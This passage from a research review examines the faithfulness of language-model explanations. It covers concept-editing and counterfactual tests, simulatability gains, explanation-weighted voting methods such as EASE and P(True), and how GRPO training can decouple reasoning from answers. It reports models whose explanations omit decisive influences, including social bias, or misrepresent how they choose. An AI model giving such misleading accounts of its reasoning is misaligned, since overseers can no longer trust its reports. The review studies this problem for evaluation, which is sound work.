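The patient's mental status affected Claude's answers more than any other concept did, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. For scale, if a model chose between two options with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and an edit changed these to 60% and 40%, the divergence would be 0.31 with natural logarithms. If the edit instead changed them to 77% and 23%, the divergence would be 0.07.

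For these three concepts alone, Claude's correlation is almost exactly −1. The reported score, which covers all the concepts and uses the pooled estimates, is −0.27, with a 90% credible interval from −0.75 to 0.22. The evidence that Claude's explanations omitted this concept is therefore stronger than the evidence about its overall score on the question.

The large effect of "alert and oriented" is odd, because it is a normal finding. The same sentence of the question also notes that the patient is anorexic, and if the edit removed or reworded that note, some of the effect would belong to a different concept. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's output sometimes contains errors and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated.

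Over all 30 medical questions, the score was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 30 questions about social bias, the scores were 0.75, 0.56 and 0.62, in the same order. The intervals overlap widely, so these results do not establish that GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, was more faithful.

A model can also score high when its explanations omit an important influence. One of the bias questions describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-3.5 almost always answered that this was undetermined. When Matton and colleagues swapped the men's wealth, it became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich. Its explanations implied an influence of wealth only 2% of the time.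 It still scored 0.72 on this question because its explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had an even larger effect on its answers.

GPT-4o scored −0.34 on the same question because its explanation left out something different. It also answered "undetermined" and explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the information about wealth was removed, the situation was no clearer, but the model often chose the man asking for help. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training that makes models cautious when a question mentions social groups. Leaving that caution out of an explanation is probably less harmful than leaving out a bias, although it led to the lower score.

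### Predicting answers to related inputs

Mayne and colleagues measure whether explanations help an observer predict the model. The model answers a question and explains its answer, in an order that they vary at random. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a related question, and predicts how the first model will answer the related one. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ its accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

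$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, they remove 10 of the 30 points of error, and the gain is one third. A negative value means the explanations mislead the predictor on balance. The precision measure in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* has no such baseline, so it also credits explanations for answers that the predictor could have guessed without them.

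Mayne and colleagues made the related questions from real records in seven datasets. Each question had two possible answers, and examples include whether a patient has heart disease and whether an employee will soon leave. They paired records that differed in at most two features and used 1,000 pairs from each dataset. The 18 models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and all except the Gemma models were reasoning models. The results are averages over five predictors.

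Explanations from every model made the predictors more accurate, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gains were 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, net of any correct predictions they spoiled. The conclusion was the same when reasoning traces replaced the explanations shown to users.

Not all of the remaining errors come from poor explanations, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated that always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would yield a gain of 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so the explanations still left out a lot.

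They also counted "highly misleading" cases, in which an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. The dilemma with the four men and four women is one of these cases. Explanations helped least on such dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on the diabetes data.

Any sensible explanation might improve predictions, even one that does not report the model's own criteria. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The models' own explanations gave the larger gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the confidence interval for each difference excluded zero.

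Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That seems reasonable, but another model's explanation provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Much of the gain may therefore come from a general account, shared by the models, of how to judge such cases.

### Whether the edits are fair

A common objection to these tests is that the edits make inputs unnatural or change more than the researcher intended. The objection clearly applies to edits that insert words. Siegel and colleagues had a language model rank the edited sentences by naturalness, found many strange ones even in the top 20%, and kept only the top 5%.

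Some edited sentences were still strange. In one ComVE pair, Qwen2.5-72B correctly rejected "Rocks may float when placed in water" in favour of "Rocks sink when placed in water". When the second sentence became "Rocks mutely sink when placed in water", the model rejected that one instead. Both sentences were now odd, so the task no longer had one clear answer. Siegel and colleagues reply that the model's reasons still matter on confusing inputs. This defence is fair, because the test checks the explanation the model wrote for the edited input. But, as Matton and colleagues object, the result may not apply to explanations of the original inputs.

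Edits by a language model read better, but their errors can be harder to notice. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records, it produced patient descriptions that were medically inconsistent. If an edit changes two things at once, the test may assign the effect to the wrong concept and then penalise the explanation for leaving that concept out.

Using real patient records avoids testing on impossible patients, but comparing two records that differ in two features cannot show which feature changed the answer. This doesn't matter for measuring prediction, though it makes the method less useful for finding a specific hidden cause.

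The objection barely applies to the nursing question or the traffic dilemma, because swapping the genders there produces an equally ordinary input and changes nothing else of substance. It is therefore a bigger problem for the average scores than for the finding that explanations sometimes omit a cause of the answer.

### Leading other models to the same answer

Pal and colleagues tested explanations on other models instead of on related inputs. They took one model's reasoning trace and had a separate model remove any sentence that stated the answer. They then placed the trace between a second model's reasoning markers and let the second model answer. The five open reasoning models ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

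Agreement rose from 25% to 66% on medical calculations, but only from 54% to 62% on the other benchmark, where the models had to infer an instruction from examples. Part of this difference may be because a trace of a calculation can contain nearly all of the arithmetic even without its final answer.

Reasoning from another model could raise or lower a model's accuracy. On the medical calculations, OpenThinker-7B's accuracy rose from 24% with its own reasoning to 44% with that of gpt-oss-20b. But gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 43% to 24% when it received the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Pal and colleagues also trained a small DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning. After training, its traces increased agreement among the other models from 11% to 39%, but accuracy was 29%, compared with 30% before.

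An explanation can lead other models to the same answer without being faithful. For example, GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures would probably lead other models to continue straight too, even though it misrepresents how GPT-5.2 chooses.

### Pessimistic and optimistic results

Work by Turpin and colleagues and by Matton and colleagues suggests that explanations are unreliable because they can omit a decisive cause. Mayne and colleagues conclude that explanations are worth keeping because they make a model easier to predict. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because one kind of test measures whether an explanation includes the decisive causes and the other measures whether it helps predict the model.

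| Test | What earns a good score | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | Mentioning the inserted words that changed the answer more often than the others | Causes other than single adjectives and adverbs |
| Concept editing | Citing concepts more often when they have larger effects | One influential concept that the explanations never cite |
| Prediction | Improving predictions over a baseline without explanations | Systematic errors on a few kinds of input |

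The same explanation can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, a predictor might face 100 questions related to the one about the nurses, ten of which swap the candidates' genders. Without an explanation, it might get 70 right. With an explanation that lists only skills, it might get 85 right but miss all ten gender swaps. The normalized gain would be 50%, higher than for any model Mayne and colleagues tested, yet the explanation would still conceal the bias. An average gain can therefore justify using explanations to form a rough idea of a model's behaviour, but someone checking for gender bias has to change the gender and look at the answers.

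The choice of questions also affects the results. Turpin and colleagues designed their bias questions to give models an innocent-looking justification for a prejudiced choice, and Matton and colleagues sampled from the same set. Mayne and colleagues mostly had models make ordinary predictions from records. In their income data, changing a person's education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more likely, while changing sex, race or age made little difference. They conclude that the failures mostly reflect difficulty in describing relevant factors, not an attempt to hide social bias. But if sex hardly affected the model's income predictions, changing it would rarely mislead a predictor, whether or not the model would have disclosed its influence.

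The studies also disagree about whether better models are more faithful. Siegel and colleagues found that faithfulness rose with size and accuracy. Mayne and colleagues found the same within the Qwen 3 family but no clear trend among proprietary models. Neither study used tasks that gave models a clear incentive to hide their reasons. Siegel and colleagues propose testing this with tasks where a model can reach the highest accuracy only by using information it has been told to ignore.

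## Experiments on voting and rejecting answers by their explanations

Self-consistency voting ignores explanations, so a response adds a full vote for its answer even if its explanation supports a different one. Researchers have therefore tried using explanations to decide which answers to accept and how much each vote should count.

The simplest approach would be to discard votes whose explanations don't support them. This helps if unsupported answers are wrong more often than supported ones, as they were for InstructGPT in Ye and Durrett's experiments. The counts below follow from the percentages they report for explain-then-predict:

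| Dataset | Correct when the explanation was consistent | Correct when it was inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic puzzles | 115 of 162 (71%) | 31 of 88 (35%) |
| HotpotQA | 152 of 228 (67%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |

These are single responses to different questions, whereas a vote compares responses to the same question. Discarding mismatched responses also doesn't help if mismatches are unrelated to errors. In the earlier example, where the model picks one of two explanations about the orange seller at random and then chooses a label from the input alone, half of the responses are mismatched. Discarding them halves the number of responses but leaves "contradiction" with the same 80% of the votes.

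The methods researchers have tested mostly rely on other properties of the explanation, such as whether it is true to the input or looks useful for finding the answer.

### Rejecting answers with false explanations

Ye and Durrett tested a rejection rule on the synthetic puzzles, with InstructGPT answering first and explaining afterwards. They took the model's five most probable answers, the maximum the service returned, each with an explanation. Starting with the most probable, they rejected answers until they reached one whose explanation had two halves that both appeared word for word in the puzzle. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

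In the earlier puzzle about who helps a nurse, the model might first choose George, with the explanation "Henry is a nurse and George helps Henry". The rule rejects George because Henry is a pilot. If the next candidate is Emma, with the explanation "Felix is a nurse and Emma helps Felix", the rule accepts the correct answer. But if the next candidate is Anna, with the explanation "Ben is a nurse and Anna calls Ben", the rule accepts a wrong answer, because both halves of the explanation are true even though it is about calling a nurse rather than helping one.

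A consistency check would catch the Anna example. It would rarely be needed here, because when InstructGPT answered before explaining, it usually supported a wrong answer by inventing a fact. The rule also depends on explanations that follow a template and on inputs that state every relevant fact.

### Adjusting probabilities with word overlap

Exact matching doesn't work for explanations in free text. For e-SNLI, Ye and Durrett instead measured the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the premise:

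$$v = \frac{|E \cap P|}{|E|},$$

where $E$ is the set of words in the explanation and $P$ the set in the premise. They then trained a small linear model, called a calibrator, to adjust the label probabilities:

$$\hat{p} = \operatorname{softmax}(W[p; v] + b).$$

Here $p$ contains the language model's probabilities for the three labels, and $[p; v]$ is $p$ with $v$ appended. The calibrator learns the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$, 15 numbers in all, from labelled examples. The label with the highest adjusted probability becomes the answer, which may differ from the language model's original answer.

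The table shows how much each step contributed on e-SNLI. All of the prompts contained 32 demonstrations, and both calibrators had 128 labelled examples.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No explanations | 56.8% |
| Explanations after the label | 59.4% |
| Explanations after the label, calibrated without $v$ | 65.4% |
| Explanations after the label, calibrated with $v$ | 68.5% |

The total gain was 11.7 points, of which word overlap contributed 3.1. More than half of the gain came from correcting the probabilities with extra labelled data, which can be done without explanations. With only 32 labels, including the overlap did not help (64.2% with it and 64.4% without).

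Word overlap is also a crude measure of whether an explanation is true. Four of the six words in "An outdoor market is not indoors" occur in the premise about the orange seller, so $v$ is 0.67. The false statement "An outdoor market is indoors" scores 0.80 because it omits "not", which the premise doesn't contain. Ye and Durrett call the overlap a weak signal.

The formula also limits what the calibrator can learn from $v$. It multiplies the overlap by one fixed number for each label and adds the result to that label's score, regardless of which label the model predicted. The calibrator can therefore learn that low overlap makes "neutral" more likely, perhaps because explanations about missing information share few words with the premise, but it cannot learn to distrust whichever label came with a low-overlap explanation. Some of the 3.1 points may reflect how people and models word explanations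 for each label rather than how reliable the explanations are.

On HotpotQA, where answers are free text, the calibrator adjusts the model's confidence in its answer instead of choosing another one. Each sentence of the explanation is scored by its highest overlap with any of the four paragraphs, and the explanation's score is the lowest of its sentence scores. A user can then reject answers with low confidence.

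Ye and Durrett evaluated this by plotting accuracy against the share of questions answered, starting with the most confident answers. The area under the curve was 59.6 without explanations, 64.4 with explanations before the answer, and 68.8 after calibration with 64 labelled examples. But the method would not detect InstructGPT's mistake about whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. Most of the words in that explanation, including both birth dates, occur in the paragraphs, and the overlap score doesn't measure whether the dates support the answer.

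### How EASE weights explanations

Yu and colleagues used the language model itself to score explanations. Their complete method, called EASE (Explanation-Aware Soft Ensemble), combines these scores with soft probability aggregation. It has five steps:

1. The explanations that people wrote for the demonstrations serve as positive examples for the scorer.
2. To get negative examples, the model explains and labels the same inputs several times, with eight other training examples in the prompt. Yu and colleagues randomly choose one explanation per input that led to a wrong label. They leave out inputs for which the model made no mistakes, so the positive and negative examples are balanced.
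3. For a new input, the model samples nine explanations, each followed by a label.
4. The model receives the positive and negative examples, the new input and one of the nine explanations. The prompt asks, "Can this explanation be used to help the model answer the question?" The probability of "Yes" becomes the weight $\omega_j$ of that explanation.
5. The method multiplies the label probabilities after each explanation by its weight, adds them up, and returns the label with the largest total:

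$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_{j=1}^{N} \omega_j\, p(y \mid \mathcal{P}, x, e_j).$$

In the earlier example with three explanations, counting the most probable labels favoured A by 2 to 1, while summing the probabilities favoured B by 1.80 to 1.20. Suppose the scorer gives the explanations weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2:

| | Weight | Probability of A | Probability of B | Weighted A | Weighted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
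| Explanation 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.405 |
| Explanation 2 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.440 | 0.360 |
| Explanation 3 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.020 | 0.180 |
| Total | | | | 0.955 | 0.945 |

The low weight on the third explanation changes the answer back to A. The margin is very small, and B would win again if that weight rose above about 0.21. The weights can therefore correct a confident mistake, but when the vote is close, a small error in the scorer can also change the result.

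### What the scorer judges

The scorer rates whether an explanation would help in reaching the right answer. It cannot rate whether the explanation supports the answer the model gave, because the scorer's prompt does not include that answer.

Weighting votes by their explanations can make a mismatch between explanation and label worse. Suppose the model writes "An outdoor market is not indoors" but gives the label "neutral". The explanation is useful, so the scorer might give it a weight of 0.9. If the method counts the labels the model gave, this adds 0.9 votes to the wrong label, more than a poor explanation would have added.

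Summing the probabilities prevents this when random sampling caused the mismatch. With the earlier probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the same explanation adds 0.63 to "contradiction", 0.225 to "neutral" and 0.045 to "entailment". But if the model gives "neutral" the highest probability after this explanation, neither half of EASE detects the mismatch, and the high weight still strengthens the wrong label.

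The negative examples have a related problem, because a wrong label does not prove that the explanation was bad. Yu and colleagues avoided predict-then-explain for this reason, but in explain-then-predict the model can also write a sensible explanation and then sample a wrong label. People wrote the positive examples and the model wrote the negative ones, so the scorer might partly learn to recognise human writing, which would help little in ranking nine explanations by the same model.

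### How much the scorer adds

Yu and colleagues tested EASE on e-SNLI, the three rounds of ANLI (a harder inference dataset that people wrote to fool models), ECQA, StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. The table gives the average accuracy over these seven datasets, in percent.

| Method | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 69.21 | 82.19 | 49.77 |
| Scorer only | 70.73 | 83.18 | 49.91 |
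| Summed probabilities only | 71.37 | 83.79 | 52.81 |
| Both | 71.92 | 84.40 | 53.28 |

Summing the probabilities helped every model more than the scorer did. Adding the scorer to the summed probabilities gained only about half a point. On its own, the scorer barely helped Llama-2-7B, the weakest of the three models, perhaps because a model that reasons poorly also judges explanations poorly.

The gain also varied between datasets. For PaLM 2-S, the complete method raised accuracy from 59.00% to 64.33% on the third round of ANLI, but only from 83.47% to 84.10% on OpenbookQA, a difference of about three of the 500 test questions. Summing without the scorer was slightly better than the complete method on the first round of ANLI and on StrategyQA.

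EASE needs extra computation for the scores and the label probabilities, so a fair comparison gives plain voting more samples. Yu and colleagues report that EASE still did better than plain voting when both had the same inference time.

Small changes in the scorer's prompt could remove its benefit. Yu and colleagues tried three pairs of words for the scorer's verdict with PaLM 2-S, including two nonsense words:

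| Words for the verdict | e-SNLI | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Yes / No | 75.01 | 78.40 |
| True / False | 73.75 | 78.23 |
| Foo / Jaa | 74.12 | 76.75 |
| No scorer, summed probabilities only | 73.84 | 78.40 |

On e-SNLI, using "Yes" and "No" scored 1.17 points higher than summing alone, but using "True" and "False" gave no gain. On StrategyQA, no pair of words beat summing alone.

Two further tests used Llama-2-7B. In the first, the prompts contained English demonstrations from e-SNLI, and the model labelled inference problems in German, French, Spanish and Chinese. Average accuracy was 44.95% with plain voting, 44.79% with the scorer alone, 46.95% with summed probabilities and 48.37% with both. The second test used arithmetic word problems. The scorer alone raised accuracy from 22.50% to 24.25% on GSM8K and from 54.33% to 56.33% on SVAMP.

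### Rival scorers and human raters

Yu and colleagues compared their scorer with four other ways of weighting the votes. The first prompted the language model for a score without examples, and the second prompted it to compare explanations in pairs. The third used word overlap, as Ye and Durrett had done, and the fourth used a separate model trained on natural language inference. None of the methods in this table summed the label probabilities.

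| Weighting | e-SNLI, PaLM 2-S | OpenbookQA, PaLM 2-S | OpenbookQA, PaLM 2-L | StrategyQA, FLAN-UL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 68.68 | 83.47 | 92.88 | 76.01 |
| EASE scorer | 69.82 | 83.68 | 93.51 | 77.78 |
| Score without examples | 66.84 | 81.38 | 88.50 | 75.15 |
| Comparison in pairs | 69.25 | 82.97 | 93.14 | 76.93 |
| Word overlap | 67.72 | 82.66 | 93.72 | 75.34 |
| Inference model | 64.87 | 82.21 | 91.52 | 76.11 |

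The EASE figure for FLAN-UL2 comes from the paper's main results, because the comparison of scorers repeats the figure for the complete method (78.70). The table leaves out PaLM 2-L on e-SNLI because the comparison lists 83.68 for the EASE scorer, while the main results list 88.21. Only 88.21 fits the average of 83.18.

Weighting votes by scores that the model gave without examples was worse than plain voting in all four cases, by more than four points for PaLM 2-L on OpenbookQA. The inference model did worst on e-SNLI, even though that is an inference task. The positive and negative examples therefore seem to matter more than using a language model as the scorer.

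Yu and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgements on 80 inputs each from e-SNLI and StrategyQA. The EASE scorer gave higher average scores to explanations that raters considered true to the input, a property that Yu and colleagues call faithfulness and Ye and Durrett call factuality. In a second test, four people chose the better of two explanations that had led to different labels, one of them correct. The raters agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75 on e-SNLI and 0.64 on StrategyQA. The scorer matched their preferences more often than word overlap or the inference model did.

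This is only limited evidence that the scorer recognises good explanations. One explanation in every pair had led to the correct label, so a rater or model that already knew the answer could prefer that explanation because of its label.

### Scoring explanations to save samples

Later methods have aimed mainly to reach the accuracy of plain voting with fewer samples. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Aware Self-Consistency*, score each response with a logistic regression trained to predict whether its answer is correct. The regression uses ten simple features. Three describe the answer, including whether it matches earlier answers, and seven describe the explanation, including its length, its number of steps, the words it shares with the question, and whether it contains an admission of a mistake.

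The method samples one response at a time and keeps those that score at least 0.5. Once it has kept five, it stops and takes a vote weighted by score. It also returns the highest-scoring explanation for the winning answer. The table compares it with plain voting over 40 samples and with adaptive consistency, an earlier method that ignores the explanations and stops once the answers show a clear majority. Each cell gives the average number of samples and the accuracy on mathematical problems.

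| Model | Plain voting | Adaptive consistency | Reasoning-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40; 87.5% | 5.89; 87.3% | 4.59; 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40; 69.1% | 12.49; 67.6% | 6.62; 69.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40; 23.0% | 23.91; 21.5% | 10.71; 23.2% |

For GPT-4, stopping early produced nearly all of the saving, and it does not require looking at the explanations. The features seem to have helped more with the weaker models, whose answers took longer to agree. However, an average of 4.59 samples does not fit the stated settings, because a method that must keep five responses cannot stop before the fifth. The exact savings are therefore uncertain.

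None of the ten features compares an explanation with its own answer. For example, changing the label after "An outdoor market is not indoors" from "contradiction" to "neutral" would not change the explanation's length or the words it shares with the question. Wan and colleagues call the explanation they return the most faithful one, but the regression is trained only to predict correct answers, so a high score does not show that the explanation describes what produced the answer.

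### Weighting by the model's confidence

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, have the model rate each complete response, including the answer. Their best score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "1" when asked after each response to rate its confidence as 0 or 1. This adds about 20 prompt tokens and one generated token, few compared with the hundreds in a typical response.

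If $c_j$ is the score of the $j$-th response, its weight in the vote is

$$\tilde{c}_j = \frac{\exp(c_j / T)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(c_i / T)}.$$

The temperature $T$, which is separate from the sampling temperature, sets how much confidence counts relative to the number of votes. Suppose one response gives answer A with a score of 0.9, and two give answer B with scores of 0.7. At $T = 1$, B wins with 62% of the weight. At $T = 0.1$, A wins with 79%. The winner changes at about $T = 0.29$, so Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned the temperature on held-out questions for each model and type of score.

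The experiments covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on mathematics, general knowledge and other reasoning tasks. The table shows how many responses plain voting needed to match weighted voting with ten. The last column shows how often a correct response scored higher than an incorrect response to the same question.

| Confidence score | Responses plain voting needed | Correct response ranked higher |
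|---|---|---|
| Stated rating, 0 or 1 | 11.1 | 52.2% |
| Stated rating, 0 to 100 | 14.4 | 56.1% |
| Average probability of the response's tokens | 14.6 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 18.6 | 62.3% |

With ten responses each, weighting votes by P(True) improved accuracy by 1.1% relative to plain voting, which would raise an accuracy of 70% to about 70.8%. The percentage saving in samples is much larger because extra votes add little once there are many.

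The stated rating of 0 or 1 had the best calibration error of the four but was the least useful for voting, which requires a score that separates good and bad responses to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If it reports a confidence of 0.95 on every easy question and 0.05 on every hard one, it is perfectly calibrated. But all of its responses to a given question have the same weight, so the weighted vote is identical to a plain one.

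P(True) could detect a mismatch, because the model rates the explanation and the answer together. To find out what affects the score, Taubenfeld and colleagues balanced a sample of 90 responses so that differences in correctness would not explain the result, and had two doctoral students look for signs of poor reasoning. The students found such signs in 67% of the low-confidence responses and 33% of the high-confidence ones.

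The most common signs were a final answer that was not among the options, hesitation between several options, and missing calculations. Only missing calculations and answers outside the options were strongly associated with low confidence. The students did not separately count explanations that supported a different answer, so it is unclear how well P(True) detects them.

### When wrong answers coincide

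Voting works best when wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose three of eight responses are correct. If the five wrong responses split 2, 2 and 1, the correct answer wins, but if all five agree, it loses. Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes such agreement more common, using Qwen3 models with the reasoning trace turned on or off. The measure is the probability that two wrong responses to the same question, drawn at random, give the same answer:

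$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong responses and $n_a$ is the number that give the wrong answer $a$. For the split of 2, 2 and 1, $C$ is 0.2. If all five agree, it is 1.

The table shows the averages from eight samples per question. The first three benchmarks contain mathematics problems with open answers, and the other two are multiple-choice.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
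|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on in all ten comparisons. Four of the differences were too uncertain to rule out zero on their own, so the evidence is mainly that all ten went in the same direction. A model also fails on fewer and probably harder questions when it reasons, which could distort the comparison, so Althoubi repeated it on questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Agreement was again higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

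Even so, voting is not necessarily less useful for reasoning models overall. With reasoning on, fewer than half of the responses were correct for an average of 13.6% of questions, compared with 36.9% with reasoning off, so shared errors could decide fewer votes. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Weighting responses is less likely to recover the correct answer when the wrong responses agree with each other. If seven of eight responses give the same wrong answer, the one correct response needs more than seven times their average weight to win. A scorer that gives only slightly more weight to better explanations will not change the result.

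### Whether the later results apply to EASE

Althoubi made 280 comparisons between plain voting and seven ways of weighting votes, and none showed a reliable gain from weighting. Whether this is evidence against EASE depends on whether any of the seven resembles EASE's scorer.

| Weight Althoubi tested | Closest earlier method |
|---|---|
| Probe of the last token, or the model's check of its own answer | P(True), for the self-check |
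| Entropy of the tokens | None |
| Log-probability | The token probability that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested |
| Length of the response | A feature that Wan and colleagues use |
| Agreement among the answers | Features that Wan and colleagues use |
| Number of hedging words, such as "maybe" | Loosely, the feature for admitted mistakes |
| Fitted combination of six signals | The regression that Wan and colleagues use |

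None of them shows the model examples of good and bad explanations. The closest is the self-check, which the model does without examples, and Althoubi does not say whether the self-check or the probe was used as the weight. Yu and colleagues had already found that scoring without examples did worse than plain voting, so a failure of the self-check would agree with their results. Althoubi's study is therefore only indirect evidence about EASE.

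Althoubi's comparison is more relevant to the later methods, though it doesn't refute them either. Wan and colleagues and Taubenfeld and colleagues mainly claim to save samples, whereas Althoubi compared accuracy and always used eight samples. Althoubi also did not test methods that discard low-scoring responses, as the reasoning-aware method does, and does not mention rescaling the weights. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' experiments, weighting by P(True) reduced the number of samples by 46% with rescaling and 32% without it.

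The tests also had little power to detect small gains, because weighting rarely changed the winning answer. When it did, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. On the largest benchmark, with 500 questions, the average improvement was 0.15 percentage points. A small benefit is possible, but a gain as large as EASE's 2 to 3 points seems unlikely from these signals.

Some signals failed in voting even though they predicted correctness well across questions. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, a randomly chosen correct response to MATH-500 was shorter than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 87% of the time. But difficult questions tend to produce long responses whether or not the answer is correct, so length may reflect the question's difficulty more than which response to trust. Counting hedging words had the same weakness. It distinguished correct from incorrect responses 81% of the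 time, but only 47%, slightly worse than chance, once Althoubi removed the effect of length.

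## Experiments that train models to match explanation and answer

Unlike prompting and voting, training changes a model's weights, so it could make explanations and answers agree whatever prompt the model later receives. But a method that improves entailment consistency, for example, may leave faithfulness unchanged.

Most of the recent methods try to repair a problem that an earlier stage of training can cause or leave in place.

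### How rewarding only the answer can separate it from the reasoning

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a program gives a reward if the answer is correct. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to the same question and converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

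$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training makes every token of a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The reasoning and the answer share one advantage, although only the answer earned it. Suppose the model writes these four responses about the orange seller, where "contradiction" is correct:

| Explanation | Label | Reward | Advantage |
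|---|---|---|---|
| An outdoor market is not indoors. | contradiction | 1 | +1 |
| There is no information about where the woman is. | contradiction | 1 | +1 |
| An outdoor market is not indoors. | neutral | 0 | −1 |
| There is no information about where the woman is. | neutral | 0 | −1 |

Each explanation appears once with a reward of +1 and once with −1, so training does not make the better explanation more probable than the worse one. After either explanation, however, "contradiction" becomes more probable and "neutral" less so. The model therefore learns to answer "contradiction" even after writing that there is no information. This happens because the model in the example can find the answer without its explanation. If good reasoning led to the correct answer more often than bad reasoning did, the same reward would make good reasoning more probable.

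Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, suggest that the KL penalty usually included in GRPO is a further cause. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy of itself. Reasoning has many more tokens than an answer, so the penalty mostly restrains the reasoning. The answers can then improve while the reasoning stays close to what the model wrote before training.

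### How often they come apart

In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how GRPO affected consistency in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts text, images and video. They compared a version finetuned on examples of reasoning with the same version after GRPO, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer agreed with the reasoning before it. Agreement fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista, which contains mathematics problems with images, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU, which contains questions about specialist videos, so most of the inconsistency was present before GRPO. Human experts who checked 50 responses from each benchmark also found less agreement after GRPO, but only by three responses on one benchmark and two on the other.

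Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.01, so the mismatch between reasoning and answers did not come from random sampling either. They also examined Video-R1-7B, another model trained with GRPO. On MMVU, 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, and 2.5% had flawed reasoning and a correct answer. The model's accuracy was 62.9%, so about half of its wrong answers followed correct reasoning. Jia and colleagues' strict accuracy metric would detect only the 2.5%, because it covers inconsistency only among correct answers.

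Chen and colleagues found a much lower rate. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on videos of people doing everyday tasks, with questions about what the person should do next. After GRPO, GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning supported the answer in 57.9% of responses. In one response, the reasoning suggested moving a ball to the golf tee, but the answer was to hit the ball with the club. This post-training rate does not by itself show how much of the inconsistency GRPO caused.

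A figure of about 25% comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, but it measures something else. For each question, their model wrote four pieces of reasoning, called thoughts, and then four answers after each one. A thought's value is the average reward of its answers:

$$V(\mathrm{th}_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} R_{i,j}$$

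Wang and colleagues convert these values into advantages for the thoughts, and the individual rewards into advantages for the answers. They call an answer inconsistent with its thought if the two advantages have opposite signs. The inconsistency rate was 25.65% when the model predicted a robot arm's path and 24.83% when it drew boxes around objects.

This measure compares the rewards of thoughts and answers, not their meanings. Each thought has the same number of answers, so an answer counts as inconsistent whenever its reward and its thought's average fall on opposite sides of the overall average. For example, if a thought correctly says that the robot is holding the bottle, and its boxes average 0.62 when the overall average is 0.60, a box that scores 0.58 is inconsistent even if it surrounds the bottle. The 25% therefore measures how often a single answer's reward is a misleading sign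 of how good its thought is, not how often the thought supports a different answer.

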